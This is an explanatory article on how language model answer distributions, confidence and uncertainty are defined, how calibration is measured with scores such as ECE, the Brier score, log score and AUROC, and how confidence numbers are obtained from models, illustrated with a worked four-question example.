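# Calibration, accuracy and interpretability of language model answer distributions

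## What is an answer distribution, and what does it mean for one to be calibrated?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Each prediction is a set of probabilities, and the program usually picks from them at random, so the same question asked ten times may get one answer seven times and another three times. The model's answer distribution on a question is the probability that it gives each possible answer. People often treat this distribution as the model's confidence, and trust an answer more if it appears nine times out of ten than if it appears four times. This is justified only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often its answers are right. A model can be calibrated without being accurate, or the reverse.

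### From a prompt to an answer

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a score, the logit, and a function known as the softmax turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole output is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the text before it. If an answer has three tokens, each with probability 0.9, the answer has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

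Users can change the probabilities with a setting called temperature, T, which divides every logit before the softmax. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token and gives the right option 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4. At T = 0.5 those become 0.69 and 0.31, and at T = 2 they become 0.55 and 0.45. As T approaches zero the model always gives its most likely token, and as T grows all tokens become equally likely. Temperature changes how far the most likely token leads the others, but never the ranking of the tokens. Two other common settings, top-p and top-k, restrict sampling to the most likely tokens, as *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains. An answer distribution therefore depends on the settings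 as well as the model, so two people can measure different spreads on the same model.

Temperature has less predictable effects on answers longer than one token, because software applies it to each token separately. In a two-token toy model built by Mattei and Loureiro, lowering the temperature over a range of settings makes the pair of tokens less predictable. The first token is almost a coin toss between two options. The slightly more likely option leaves the second token nearly a coin toss too, while the other leaves it nearly certain. Lowering the temperature makes the model choose the more likely option more often, so the second token is more often close to a coin toss. Whether this matters much in real language models is still an open question.

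### Base models, post-training and reasoning

Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They then adjust it in post-training, using examples of instructions with good responses, human preferences between responses, or rewards for correct answers. The assistants that most people use have gone through post-training, which changes the token probabilities and therefore the answer distribution.

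Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice called chain-of-thought reasoning. It began as a prompting technique (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026, *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*), and developers later built it into training. A model that skips these steps can answer a multiple-choice question in one token, and anyone with access to the token probabilities can read the answer distribution directly from them. When a model first generates a long reasoning trace, its answer probabilities depend on which trace it happened to write.

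The distribution of interest then has to take in all the traces. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, write it as a sum. If x is the prompt, z a reasoning trace and a an answer, the probability of the answer is

m(a | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) · π(a | x, z)

where π(z | x) is the chance that the model writes trace z, and π(a | x, z) is the chance that it then gives answer a. An answer can score highly because many different lines of reasoning lead to it, even if each of them is individually unlikely.

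Nobody can list every trace, so researchers estimate the sum by repeated sampling. They run the model N times on the same question, discard the reasoning, and count how often each answer appears. To count, they need a rule for which outputs are the same answer, since "12" and "the answer is twelve" are different strings. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use a fixed parser that maps each output to a label. This works well for option letters and numbers, but much less well for essays, proofs and programs, where one solution can take many forms.

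The accuracy of an estimated answer distribution also depends on the number of samples, N. If a model gives an answer with probability p, the typical error of that answer's observed share is √(p(1 − p)/N). With p = 0.6 and ten samples, the error is about 0.15, so a six-to-four split is weak evidence about which answer the model is more likely to give. A fair coin gives six or more heads in ten tosses 38% of the time. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses 1,024 reasoning traces per question at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2. With that many samples, the error falls to about 0.015, and the share of correct samples is a good estimate of the model's chance of answering that question correctly.

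### Four questions, ten samples each

In an invented example, a model answers four multiple-choice questions ten times each. Sample agreement is the share of a question's ten samples that give the most common answer. For simplicity, we treat the observed shares as the true probabilities.

| Question | Right samples | Wrong samples | Sample agreement | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | right |
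| Q2 | 6 | 4 on one option | 0.6 | right |
| Q3 | 1 | 9 on one option | 0.9 | wrong |
| Q4 | 3 | 4 on one option, 3 on another | 0.4 | wrong |

Mean sample agreement is (1.0 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.4)/4 = 0.725. Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, depends on what counts as the model's answer. If it is a single sample per question, accuracy is 0.5 on average, because 20 of the 40 samples are right. If it is the most common answer to each question, accuracy is also 0.5, because that answer is right on Q1 and Q2 but wrong on Q3 and Q4. The two figures match because using the most common answer raises accuracy on Q2 from 0.6 to 1, a gain of 0.4, and lowers it on Q3 from 0.1 to 0 and on Q4 from 0.3 to 0, a total loss of 0.4. Agreement is 0.9 or more on Q1 and Q3, but the most common answer to Q3 is wrong.

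Scoring accuracy takes an answer key. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers, supply one, and four of them come up often in research on confidence:

- GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists to be hard to look up.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for secondary-school students in which every answer is an integer.
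- MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects, with up to ten options each.
- SimpleQA has short factual questions that the model must answer without a list of options.

### Confidence and uncertainty

Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that a particular answer is correct. It can come from token probabilities, agreement between samples, or a number the model writes when asked. Uncertainty is how widely the possible answers are spread. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) writes uncertainty as U(x), which depends only on the question x, and confidence as C(x, s), which also depends on a particular answer s. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the capital of France as an example. Uncertainty accounts for every candidate answer, including Paris, Toulouse and Lyon, while confidence in Paris is the probability of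 that one answer.

A standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p(a) log p(a), which is zero when every sample agrees. With natural logarithms it is 0 for Q1, 0.67 for Q2, 0.33 for Q3 and 1.09 for Q4. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use exp(H) as the effective number of answers, which gives about 1, 2, 1.4 and 3. They also stress that entropy measures how concentrated the probability is, regardless of which answers it falls on. Q3 would have the same entropy if nine samples were right and one wrong.

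Low confidence and high uncertainty are different, though many papers treat them as the same thing, often without harm. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that low uncertainty with low confidence is fairly common in generated text, because the output is a random draw. In Q3, for example, the spread is narrow, yet one user in ten receives the rare answer, which happens to be right but in which the model's confidence is only 0.1. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the two quantities also guide different decisions: confidence guides whether to accept an answer or rank it above another, and uncertainty guides whether to abstain or use a tool.

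### The condition for calibration

Sample agreement of 0.9 on Q3 is a correct description of what the model does. To use it as a 90% probability of being right is a further step, and calibration is the test of that step. A confidence measure is calibrated if, for every value c,

Pr(correct | confidence = c) = c

If a model is calibrated, about eighty of every hundred answers it gives with confidence 0.8 should be right. Mattei and Loureiro distinguish next-token calibration, which applies to a model's predictions of the next token, from semantic calibration, which applies to its answers to questions. A reader deciding whether to trust an answer needs semantic calibration.

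The condition applies to a whole set of answers, so no single answer can meet or fail it. Whether a model meets it also depends on the questions, since a model may be calibrated on school mathematics and overconfident on law. In the example, mean agreement is 0.725 and the most common answer is right on half the questions, so agreement used as confidence is too high by 0.225 on average. On Q1 and Q3 the gap widens to 0.45, because mean agreement is 0.95 and only one of the two answers is right. Four questions are far too few to judge a real model. With one question at each level of agreement, the observed frequency of right answers at that level can only be 0 or 1, and the scores researchers use need many answers at similar levels of confidence.

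The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. By 1920 the US Weather Bureau's office in Roswell, New Mexico, was issuing numerical rain probabilities, and in 1965 the National Weather Service began issuing them to the public nationwide, according to *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984). *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) checked 85 rain forecasts against the weather and found that rain followed only about half of those that had put its probability at 80% or more. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gave the definition that statisticians still quote: in the long run, 30% of the events to which a forecaster assigns a probability of 30% should occur. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) applied this test to classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. On one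 set of images, an old five-layer network had average confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but substantially overconfident. Calibration is harder to test in language models. A classifier gives each class one probability, but a language model writes free text, so many strings can express the same answer and nobody can list all the possible answers in advance.

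### Calibration without discrimination

A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day is perfectly calibrated, as Dawid noted, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella today. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a language model that assigns 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

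It lacks discrimination, the extent to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, which depends only on the order of the confidences. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses two answers, one right and one wrong, to show that neither calibration nor discrimination implies the other. Calibration is perfect if both answers have confidence 0.5, but the ranking is then no better than chance. If the right one has 0.95 and the wrong one 0.90, the ranking is perfect but the confidence is far too high, since only half the answers are right. For the four questions, the ranking is better than chance but imperfect. Agreement puts the right answer higher in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong majority answer. The exception is Q2 against Q3, where the wrong answer has 0.9 and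 the right one 0.6.

When a confidence signal discriminates weakly, using it to filter out errors also removes many valid answers. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% with a well-calibrated signal of middling discrimination required discarding 52% of the valid answers. Confusingly, some researchers use "calibration" to mean discrimination, the ranking property. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), which evaluates 20 models on six benchmarks, explicitly uses the term this way. A model that is "well calibrated" by its definition could still assign a confidence of 0.9 to answers that are right half the time.

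## How is calibration measured, and what can a good score conceal?

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that standard measures of calibration need a confidence for each answer and a mark for whether the answer is right. In the four-question example, sample agreement gives the most common answers confidences of 1.0, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, and their marks are 1, 1, 0 and 0. How good these confidences look depends on the score used and, for the most popular score, on a setting that researchers rarely justify in their papers.

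### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram shows how often answers are right at each level of confidence. To draw one, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plot each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence.

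Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, and acc(b) and conf(b) are that bin's accuracy and mean confidence. For the four questions, the result depends on the number of equal-width bins:

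- With one bin, mean confidence is 0.725 and accuracy is 0.5, so ECE is 0.225.
- With two bins, Q4 is alone in the lower one, with a gap of 0.4. The other three questions have mean confidence 0.833 and accuracy 0.667, a gap of 0.167. ECE is ¼ × 0.4 + ¾ × 0.167 = 0.225.
- With four bins, Q4 and Q2 are each alone, with gaps of 0.4. Q1 and Q3 share the top bin, with a gap of 0.45. ECE is ¼ × 0.4 + ¼ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.45 = 0.425.

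The error nearly doubles although the answers and confidences are the same. The cause is Q2, which was answered correctly but with a confidence of only 0.6. In a wide bin, this underconfidence cancels part of the overconfidence on Q3, whereas in a bin of its own it adds to the total. Splitting a bin can therefore raise ECE but never lower it.

Researchers don't all use the same number of bins. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) uses ten of equal width, a common choice for language models, while fifteen has been the usual number for image classifiers. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use twenty and take the square root of the mean squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight. These choices alone may explain the difference between an ECE of 0.1 in one paper and 0.15 in another.

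### The Brier score, the log score and honest probabilities

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence c_i and its mark y_i:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

For the four questions it is (0 + 0.16 + 0.81 + 0.16)/4 = 0.2825. Lower is better, and most of the total comes from Q3, the confident wrong answer. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25, so sample agreement does slightly worse here than no information at all. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for every possible outcome, which doubles the figure when there are two outcomes.)

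The log score penalizes confident errors more heavily. For an answer with confidence c, it is −ln(c) if the answer is right and −ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. The four questions contribute 0, 0.51, 2.30 and 0.51, for a mean of 0.83, while a constant confidence of 0.5 would give 0.69. A single wrong answer with confidence 1.0 makes the log score infinite. This is a problem when confidence is measured by sample agreement, because ten identical samples give a confidence of exactly 1.0. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the log score is the standard way to score the probabilities that language models give to whole sequences of text.

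Both are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that the true probability, and no other, gets the best expected score. Suppose an answer has a chance q of being right and the model states p. The squared error is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² otherwise, so the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part doesn't depend on p, so the expected score is lowest when p = q. Misstating the chance by 0.1 raises the expected score by 0.01. The log score has the same property, but many natural-looking scores don't. If the score is the absolute error, |p − y|, and the true chance is 0.7, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.4p. This is lowest at p = 1, so a model would get its best expected score by stating certainty in an answer that is wrong 30% of the time.

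### Ranking answers and choosing which to keep

AUROC measures discrimination, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the probability of winning the bet, with ties counting as half a win. For the four questions it is 0.75, because the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Halving all four confidences would not change AUROC, since it depends only on their order.

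A related tool, the risk-coverage curve, plots the share of answers that are wrong (risk) against the share of questions that the system answers (coverage). The system starts with its most confident answer and adds the others in order of confidence. In the example the order is Q1, Q3, Q2, Q4, so risk is 0 at a coverage of one quarter, then 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The mean of these four values, 0.33, is the area under the curve, often written AURC. A perfect ranking of the same answers would give 0.21, and a random one would give 0.5 on average.

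The confidence below which a model should decline to answer depends on the probabilities themselves, not only on how they rank the answers. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) uses the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and being without one in the rain is a loss of 0.9, carrying an umbrella minimizes the expected loss whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1. That threshold is right for any calibrated forecast, even a crude one, if the person deciding has no other information.

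The same reasoning applies to abstaining. Under Chow's rejection rule (1970), a system declines a question when its chance of error exceeds the penalty for declining, with the penalty for an error set at 1. Suppose the penalty for declining is 0.3. Using sample agreement as its confidence, the system would answer Q1 and Q3 and decline Q2 and Q4, for a total penalty of 1.6 from one error and two refusals. Declining all four questions would have given a total of only 1.2, so following the confidences is worse here than ignoring them, despite a respectable AUROC of 0.75.

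### One set of answers, three sets of confidences

The table keeps the four answers fixed and changes only the confidences. Lower is better in every column except AUROC.

| Confidence on Q1, Q2, Q3, Q4 | ECE (four bins) | Brier | Log score | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.4 (sample agreement) | 0.425 | 0.2825 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (average accuracy) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
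| 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 (invented) | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.21 |

The second row shows calibration without discrimination. Matta and colleagues prove that a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero, because all its answers fall into one bin whose mean confidence equals its accuracy. Anyone who knows a model's accuracy on a benchmark can therefore produce an ECE of zero there without reading the questions.

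The third row is the most useful of the three, since a user could separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. It is also miscalibrated, because answers with confidence 0.8 are always right and answers with confidence 0.2 are always wrong. It scores worse than the constant on ECE but far better on the Brier score, the log score and AUROC. So a lower Brier score does not necessarily mean better calibration, although it is often described that way in popular explanations. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, lists this misconception among five common errors in clinical research.

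### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A. H. Murphy, a meteorologist, showed in 1973 why the Brier score and calibration can move in opposite directions. Take all the answers that have the same confidence c_k, and let a_k be the share of them that are right. Their mean squared error has two parts, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy and the variance of the marks:

(c_k − a_k)² + a_k(1 − a_k)

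Now average over all the confidence levels, giving level k a weight w_k equal to its share of the answers. Let a be the overall accuracy. The variance of all the marks, a(1 − a), equals the average variance within levels plus the variance between levels, so

Σ_k w_k a_k(1 − a_k) = a(1 − a) − Σ_k w_k (a_k − a)²

Substituting this gives the split, which *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) also sets out:

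Brier = Σ_k w_k (c_k − a_k)² − Σ_k w_k (a_k − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term, reliability, is zero for a calibrated model, so lower is better despite the name. The second, resolution, measures how far accuracy at each confidence level differs from overall accuracy. The third, uncertainty, depends only on overall accuracy, not on the spread of a model's answers. For the constant confidence of 0.5, the split is 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. For the invented confidences, it is 0.04 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.04. The second model's poor calibration worsens its score by 0.04, and its resolution improves it by 0.25.

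The terms add up exactly to the Brier score only if all the answers in each bin have the same confidence. With the sample-agreement figures in two bins, the terms add up to 0.2275, while the Brier score is 0.2825. The difference comes from variation inside the upper bin.

Two models' Brier scores are comparable only on the same questions, because even perfect predictions score badly when outcomes are hard to predict. In simulations by Hoessly, perfect predictions had a median Brier score of 0.167 when the true chances were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Predictions that were deliberately 0.1 too high had a median of 0.064 on another set, where outcomes were easier to predict. A reader who compared only those two figures would prefer the biased model. Even on the same questions, accuracy still affects the comparison between language models, because each model answers a different set of questions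 correctly.

### Errors from binning and small samples

In small samples, ECE also tends to be too high for well-calibrated models. If a bin holds 20 answers, each with an 80% chance of being right, the share of right answers will typically differ from 0.8 by about 0.09 by chance alone. ECE adds up the absolute sizes of these differences, so they can't cancel between bins. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model with confidences like those of a real image classifier. Across a million simulated samples of 200 answers each, ECE with 15 equal-width bins was systematically large, even though the true calibration error was zero.

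Using fewer bins reduces this noise but lets more real errors cancel inside each bin, as the errors on Q2 and Q3 did. With unlimited data, the noise disappears and only the cancellation remains, so binned ECE can understate the true error but not overstate it. The best number of bins therefore grows with the number of answers.

The measured calibration error also depends on how the answers are divided into bins. Equal-width bins each cover the same range of confidence, while equal-mass bins each hold the same number of answers. Many models give most of their answers a confidence near 1, so equal-width bins put most answers in the top bin and leave too few in the others for a stable estimate. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with equal-mass bins. They also tested a debiased estimate, which subtracts the error expected from chance alone, and their own method, which keeps adding bins as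 long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. The debiased estimate worked better for perfectly calibrated models, and their own method worked better for miscalibrated ones.

These details can change practical decisions. Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods for adjusting confidence after training on ten image classifiers, looking for the one that left the smallest true calibration error. Choosing by ordinary ECE identified the best method for three of the ten models, while choosing by their adaptive version identified it for seven. They estimated the true error from fitted curves, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain.

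Debiasing also reduces the number of answers needed to estimate calibration error. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that with B bins, the number needed to estimate squared calibration error is proportional to B for the ordinary estimate and √B for the debiased one. Ignoring logarithmic factors, going from 25 bins to 100 would then require four times as many answers for the ordinary estimate and twice as many for the debiased one.

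### Distance from calibration

ECE can also jump when confidences barely change, and better estimates can't fix this. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives a two-point example, which can be restated with one right answer and one wrong answer. If both have confidence 0.5, ECE is 0. If the right answer's confidence rises to 0.501 and the wrong one's falls to 0.499, the exact ECE, computed without bins, becomes 0.499, even though the confidences are now slightly more informative. With bins, the result depends on whether their number is odd or even. An odd number keeps both answers in the middle bin, so ECE is 0, while an even number puts a boundary at 0.5 that separates them, so ECE is about 0.5.

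Błasiok and colleagues propose instead to measure how far the confidences would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. This distance is at most 0.001 in the two-answer case and exactly 0.225 for the four questions. Mean confidence on the four questions is 0.725 and any calibrated set must have mean 0.5, so the average change can't be smaller than 0.225. Leaving Q1 at 1.0 and lowering the other three to 1/3 gives this minimum, since one of those three answers is right. The four-bin ECE of 0.425 overstates the distance.

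The exact distance is rarely practical to compute. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no fast method is known and probably none exists. An efficient method does exist for the special case where every question counts equally and every outcome is fixed, as in the example.

Several substitutes are easy to compute and stay close to the distance. One is smooth calibration error, the largest possible average of w(c) · (y − c), where w is any function with values between −1 and 1 that changes no faster than c does. Gopalan and Hu show that removing the limit on how fast w changes gives ECE. Without the limit, w can be −1 at 0.499 and +1 at 0.501, which produces the jump. With the limit, those two values can differ by at most 0.002, so the error stays near zero.

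Błasiok and colleagues recommend two other measures for practical work. One compares answers with nearby confidences using a weighting function called the Laplace kernel, and the other uses bins with random widths and positions. They advise anyone who must use ordinary bins to shift all the boundaries by a random amount and add the average bin width to the result. This makes the result an upper bound on the true distance, but with ten bins it adds 0.1, and reported errors are often about that size.

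A similarly named measure, smooth ECE, replaces the bins with a moving weighted average of the gaps between confidence and outcome. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that it sets the width of this average automatically, so there is no number of bins to choose. The constant-confidence model still scores as perfectly calibrated on all of these revised measures. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that plots of smooth ECE made it hard to choose between two adjustment methods, because the plots leave out sharpness, which is closely related to resolution.

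### Groups hidden inside one confidence level

Calibration describes averages. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated test that assigns a 60% risk of cancer to a group of patients. Sixty per cent of them do have cancer, but half the group could all have it, along with only 20% of the other half. The test would then be calibrated but give the wrong risk for every patient. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate this error, known as the grouping loss. For the Brier score, it is the variance of the true probabilities among cases given the same confidence.

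In the earlier split, the term a_k(1 − a_k) at each confidence level is the grouping loss plus an irreducible part that comes from chance. If the two kinds of patient are equally common, a_k(1 − a_k) is 0.24. The true chances, 1.0 and 0.2, each lie 0.4 from their mean, so the grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16, and the remaining 0.08 is irreducible. A better test could therefore remove two thirds of the error that remains after perfect calibration.

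Nobody observes the true chance for a single case, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide the cases at one confidence level into regions with similar inputs and compare accuracy between regions. This gives a lower bound on the grouping loss, because it misses differences within a region. But wide confidence bins make the loss look larger than it is, because they mix answers with different confidences.

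Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) looked for the same problem in language models in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*. They asked Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and estimated its confidence from how consistent its repeated answers were. Overall, the reliability diagram was close to the diagonal. When they split the results by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and the French but very poor for Indians and Chinese. Adjusting the confidences separately for each group reduced both the Brier score and the grouping loss.

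Their summary figures barely show the failure. On birth dates, the estimated grouping loss for this model was only 0.0021, against a Brier score of 0.114. The estimate is a lower bound and averages over everyone, so a small, badly calibrated group contributes little to it. Finding such a group requires a separate diagram for each group. Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires calibration within every group in a large collection. Gopalan and Hu explain that if the collection is rich enough, multicalibration also guarantees accurate predictions, which ordinary calibration doesn't. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) takes a simpler approach and counts the categories of question in which a model both judges its own answers accurately enough and keeps its calibration error below a set limit.

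A well-calibrated model can also give confidences that contradict each other. Matta and colleagues used questions that take two steps, such as naming a film's director and then that person's birthplace. Supplying the answer to the first step can only make the question easier, so confidence should not fall. When confidence was measured as agreement among 16 sampled answers, it fell on 31% of questions for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model. Some of these falls are probably noise, because chance alone can move agreement among 16 samples by more than 0.1. When the model stated its confidence in words, the rate was only 4.9%. But nearly all the stated values were close to 1, which leaves little room for a fall, so the lower rate doesn't show that the model reasoned better about probability.

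### Scoring open-ended answers

Confidence and correctness are harder to define for open-ended questions. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) propose Sem-ECE. They sample many answers to each question and use a second language model to group those with the same meaning. The share of samples in the largest group serves as the confidence. A grader compares the answers with a reference answer, and the calibration error is then calculated as ordinary ECE with ten bins.

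Using the same samples to choose the answer and to measure its share biases the confidence upwards. If a model is exactly split between two answers, one of them will usually lead by chance in ten samples, and the leader's share averages 0.62 although its true probability is 0.5. Wang and colleagues therefore tested a held-out version, which chooses the answer on half the samples and measures its share on the other half. This estimate is unbiased for the chosen answer, but it has a smaller, downward bias as an estimate of the most likely answer's probability, because the first half sometimes picks a different answer.

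Wang and colleagues tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on SimpleQA, PopQA (questions about little-known people and things) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions in many subjects). With 50 samples per question, the held-out version gave the lower ECE in all 15 combinations of model and question set. It also beat the models' stated confidence in 12 of the 15, though that comparison was somewhat unfavourable to stated confidence because they counted any response without a readable figure as 100% confident.

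Holding out samples reduced the calibration error by only 0.006 to 0.020, and the held-out errors ranged from 0.17 to 0.67. Sampling bias therefore explains very little of the miscalibration with 50 samples. The main cause is that the models repeat wrong answers. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 had a mean agreement of 0.835 but an accuracy of 0.482. Its stated confidence was better calibrated than its agreement, with an ECE of 0.20 compared with 0.35.

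A worse measurement can also produce a lower ECE. Wang and colleagues prove that for some questions where the top two answers are fairly close, the held-out version gives a lower ECE than the same-sample version but lies further from the value that unlimited sampling would give. The ECE is lower because the held-out version's downward bias happens to offset the models' overconfidence.

Sem-ECE works for short factual answers, where two responses either mean the same thing or don't. A long answer may contain both true and false statements, so a single mark for the whole response loses information. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) scores individual claims instead. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider it an unsolved problem to define confidence and correctness for free-form text.

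### Which scores to report together

Recent work mostly agrees that one score isn't enough. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends ECE and AUROC together, to catch cases like the constant confidence. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) adds accuracy, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* adds the area under the risk-coverage curve, and the claim-level study combines ECE, smooth ECE, the Brier score and AUROC. A reasonable minimum is accuracy, a calibration error with its binning stated, AUROC and one proper scoring rule. The number of answers and separate results for important groups should be reported too, since small samples and averages can each make the scores misleading.

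Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC harder to interpret and less useful in deployment than calibration. That seems right for a person reading a single stated probability, but less convincing for a system that discards its least confident answers or passes them to a human, because the ranking of answers by confidence then determines how many errors get through.

Developers of leading models publish few calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although the reports covered dozens of capability and safety benchmarks. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had included calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want leaderboards to add a calibration column, and note that most benchmarks already grade answers, as this would require.

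## How is a confidence number obtained from a language model?

Every score in the previous section needs a confidence for each answer, but a language model's reply doesn't normally include one. Researchers mostly get it in one of four ways. They read the probability the model assigns to the answer's tokens, ask the model whether its answer is true, ask it to state its confidence as a number, or sample more answers and count how many agree. These methods need different access to the model and different amounts of computation.

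| Method | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | probabilities of the generated tokens | none |
| P(True) | probabilities of the next token after a follow-up question | one short call |
| Verbalized confidence | text only | a few tokens or one short call |
| Sample agreement | text only | several more full answers |

Access can determine which methods are usable, because some commercial services return only text. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods, of which 11 work from text alone and 16 need token probabilities or other internal values. Some services return probabilities for only the most likely tokens. These are often enough for P(True), and *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) requests the top 20 for this method.

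### The probability of the answer's tokens

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls as the answer gets longer. If every token has probability 0.95, a five-token answer has probability 0.77 and a twenty-token answer 0.36. Length normalization removes this effect by taking the geometric mean:

confidence = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_L)^(1/L)

Here L is the number of tokens, and both answers now get 0.95. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this amounts to assuming uncertainty doesn't depend on length. They add that it has worked in practice but has little theoretical justification.

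The geometric mean can also be high when the model is unsure of the one word that matters. Suppose a model writes "The battle took place in 1066", giving each of the first five words probability 0.99 and the year 0.3. The product is 0.29, close to the model's probability for the year, but the geometric mean is 0.81.

Whether averaging or summing log-probabilities works better depends on the model. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares the two methods on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Averaging gave the better Brier score for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model (0.427, against 0.582 for summing), while summing gave the better score for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model (0.204, against 0.268 for averaging).

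The text before the answer affects the number even more. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* kept each answer fixed and changed only the prompt in which the token probabilities were read, using five open models and four sets of questions. The mean length-normalized probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. The models' stated confidence in the same answers had an AUROC of 0.702, so token probability did better than stated confidence only when read in the original prompt. Most of the change came from the instruction, and a plain request for a short guess produced much of it. A system that uses a model's confidence in its own answer should therefore read the probabilities in the prompt that produced the answer.

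### When the first token is an option letter

Multiple-choice questions seem to avoid the problem of length, since the answer can be a single letter. Researchers often take the model's answer to be whichever of A, B, C and D is most probable as the first token of the reply. According to *Look at the Text* (2024), this suited early models, which followed instructions too poorly for their written replies to be interpreted. But a chat model may start with "Sure" or refuse to answer, and the most probable first letter may not be the one it goes on to choose.

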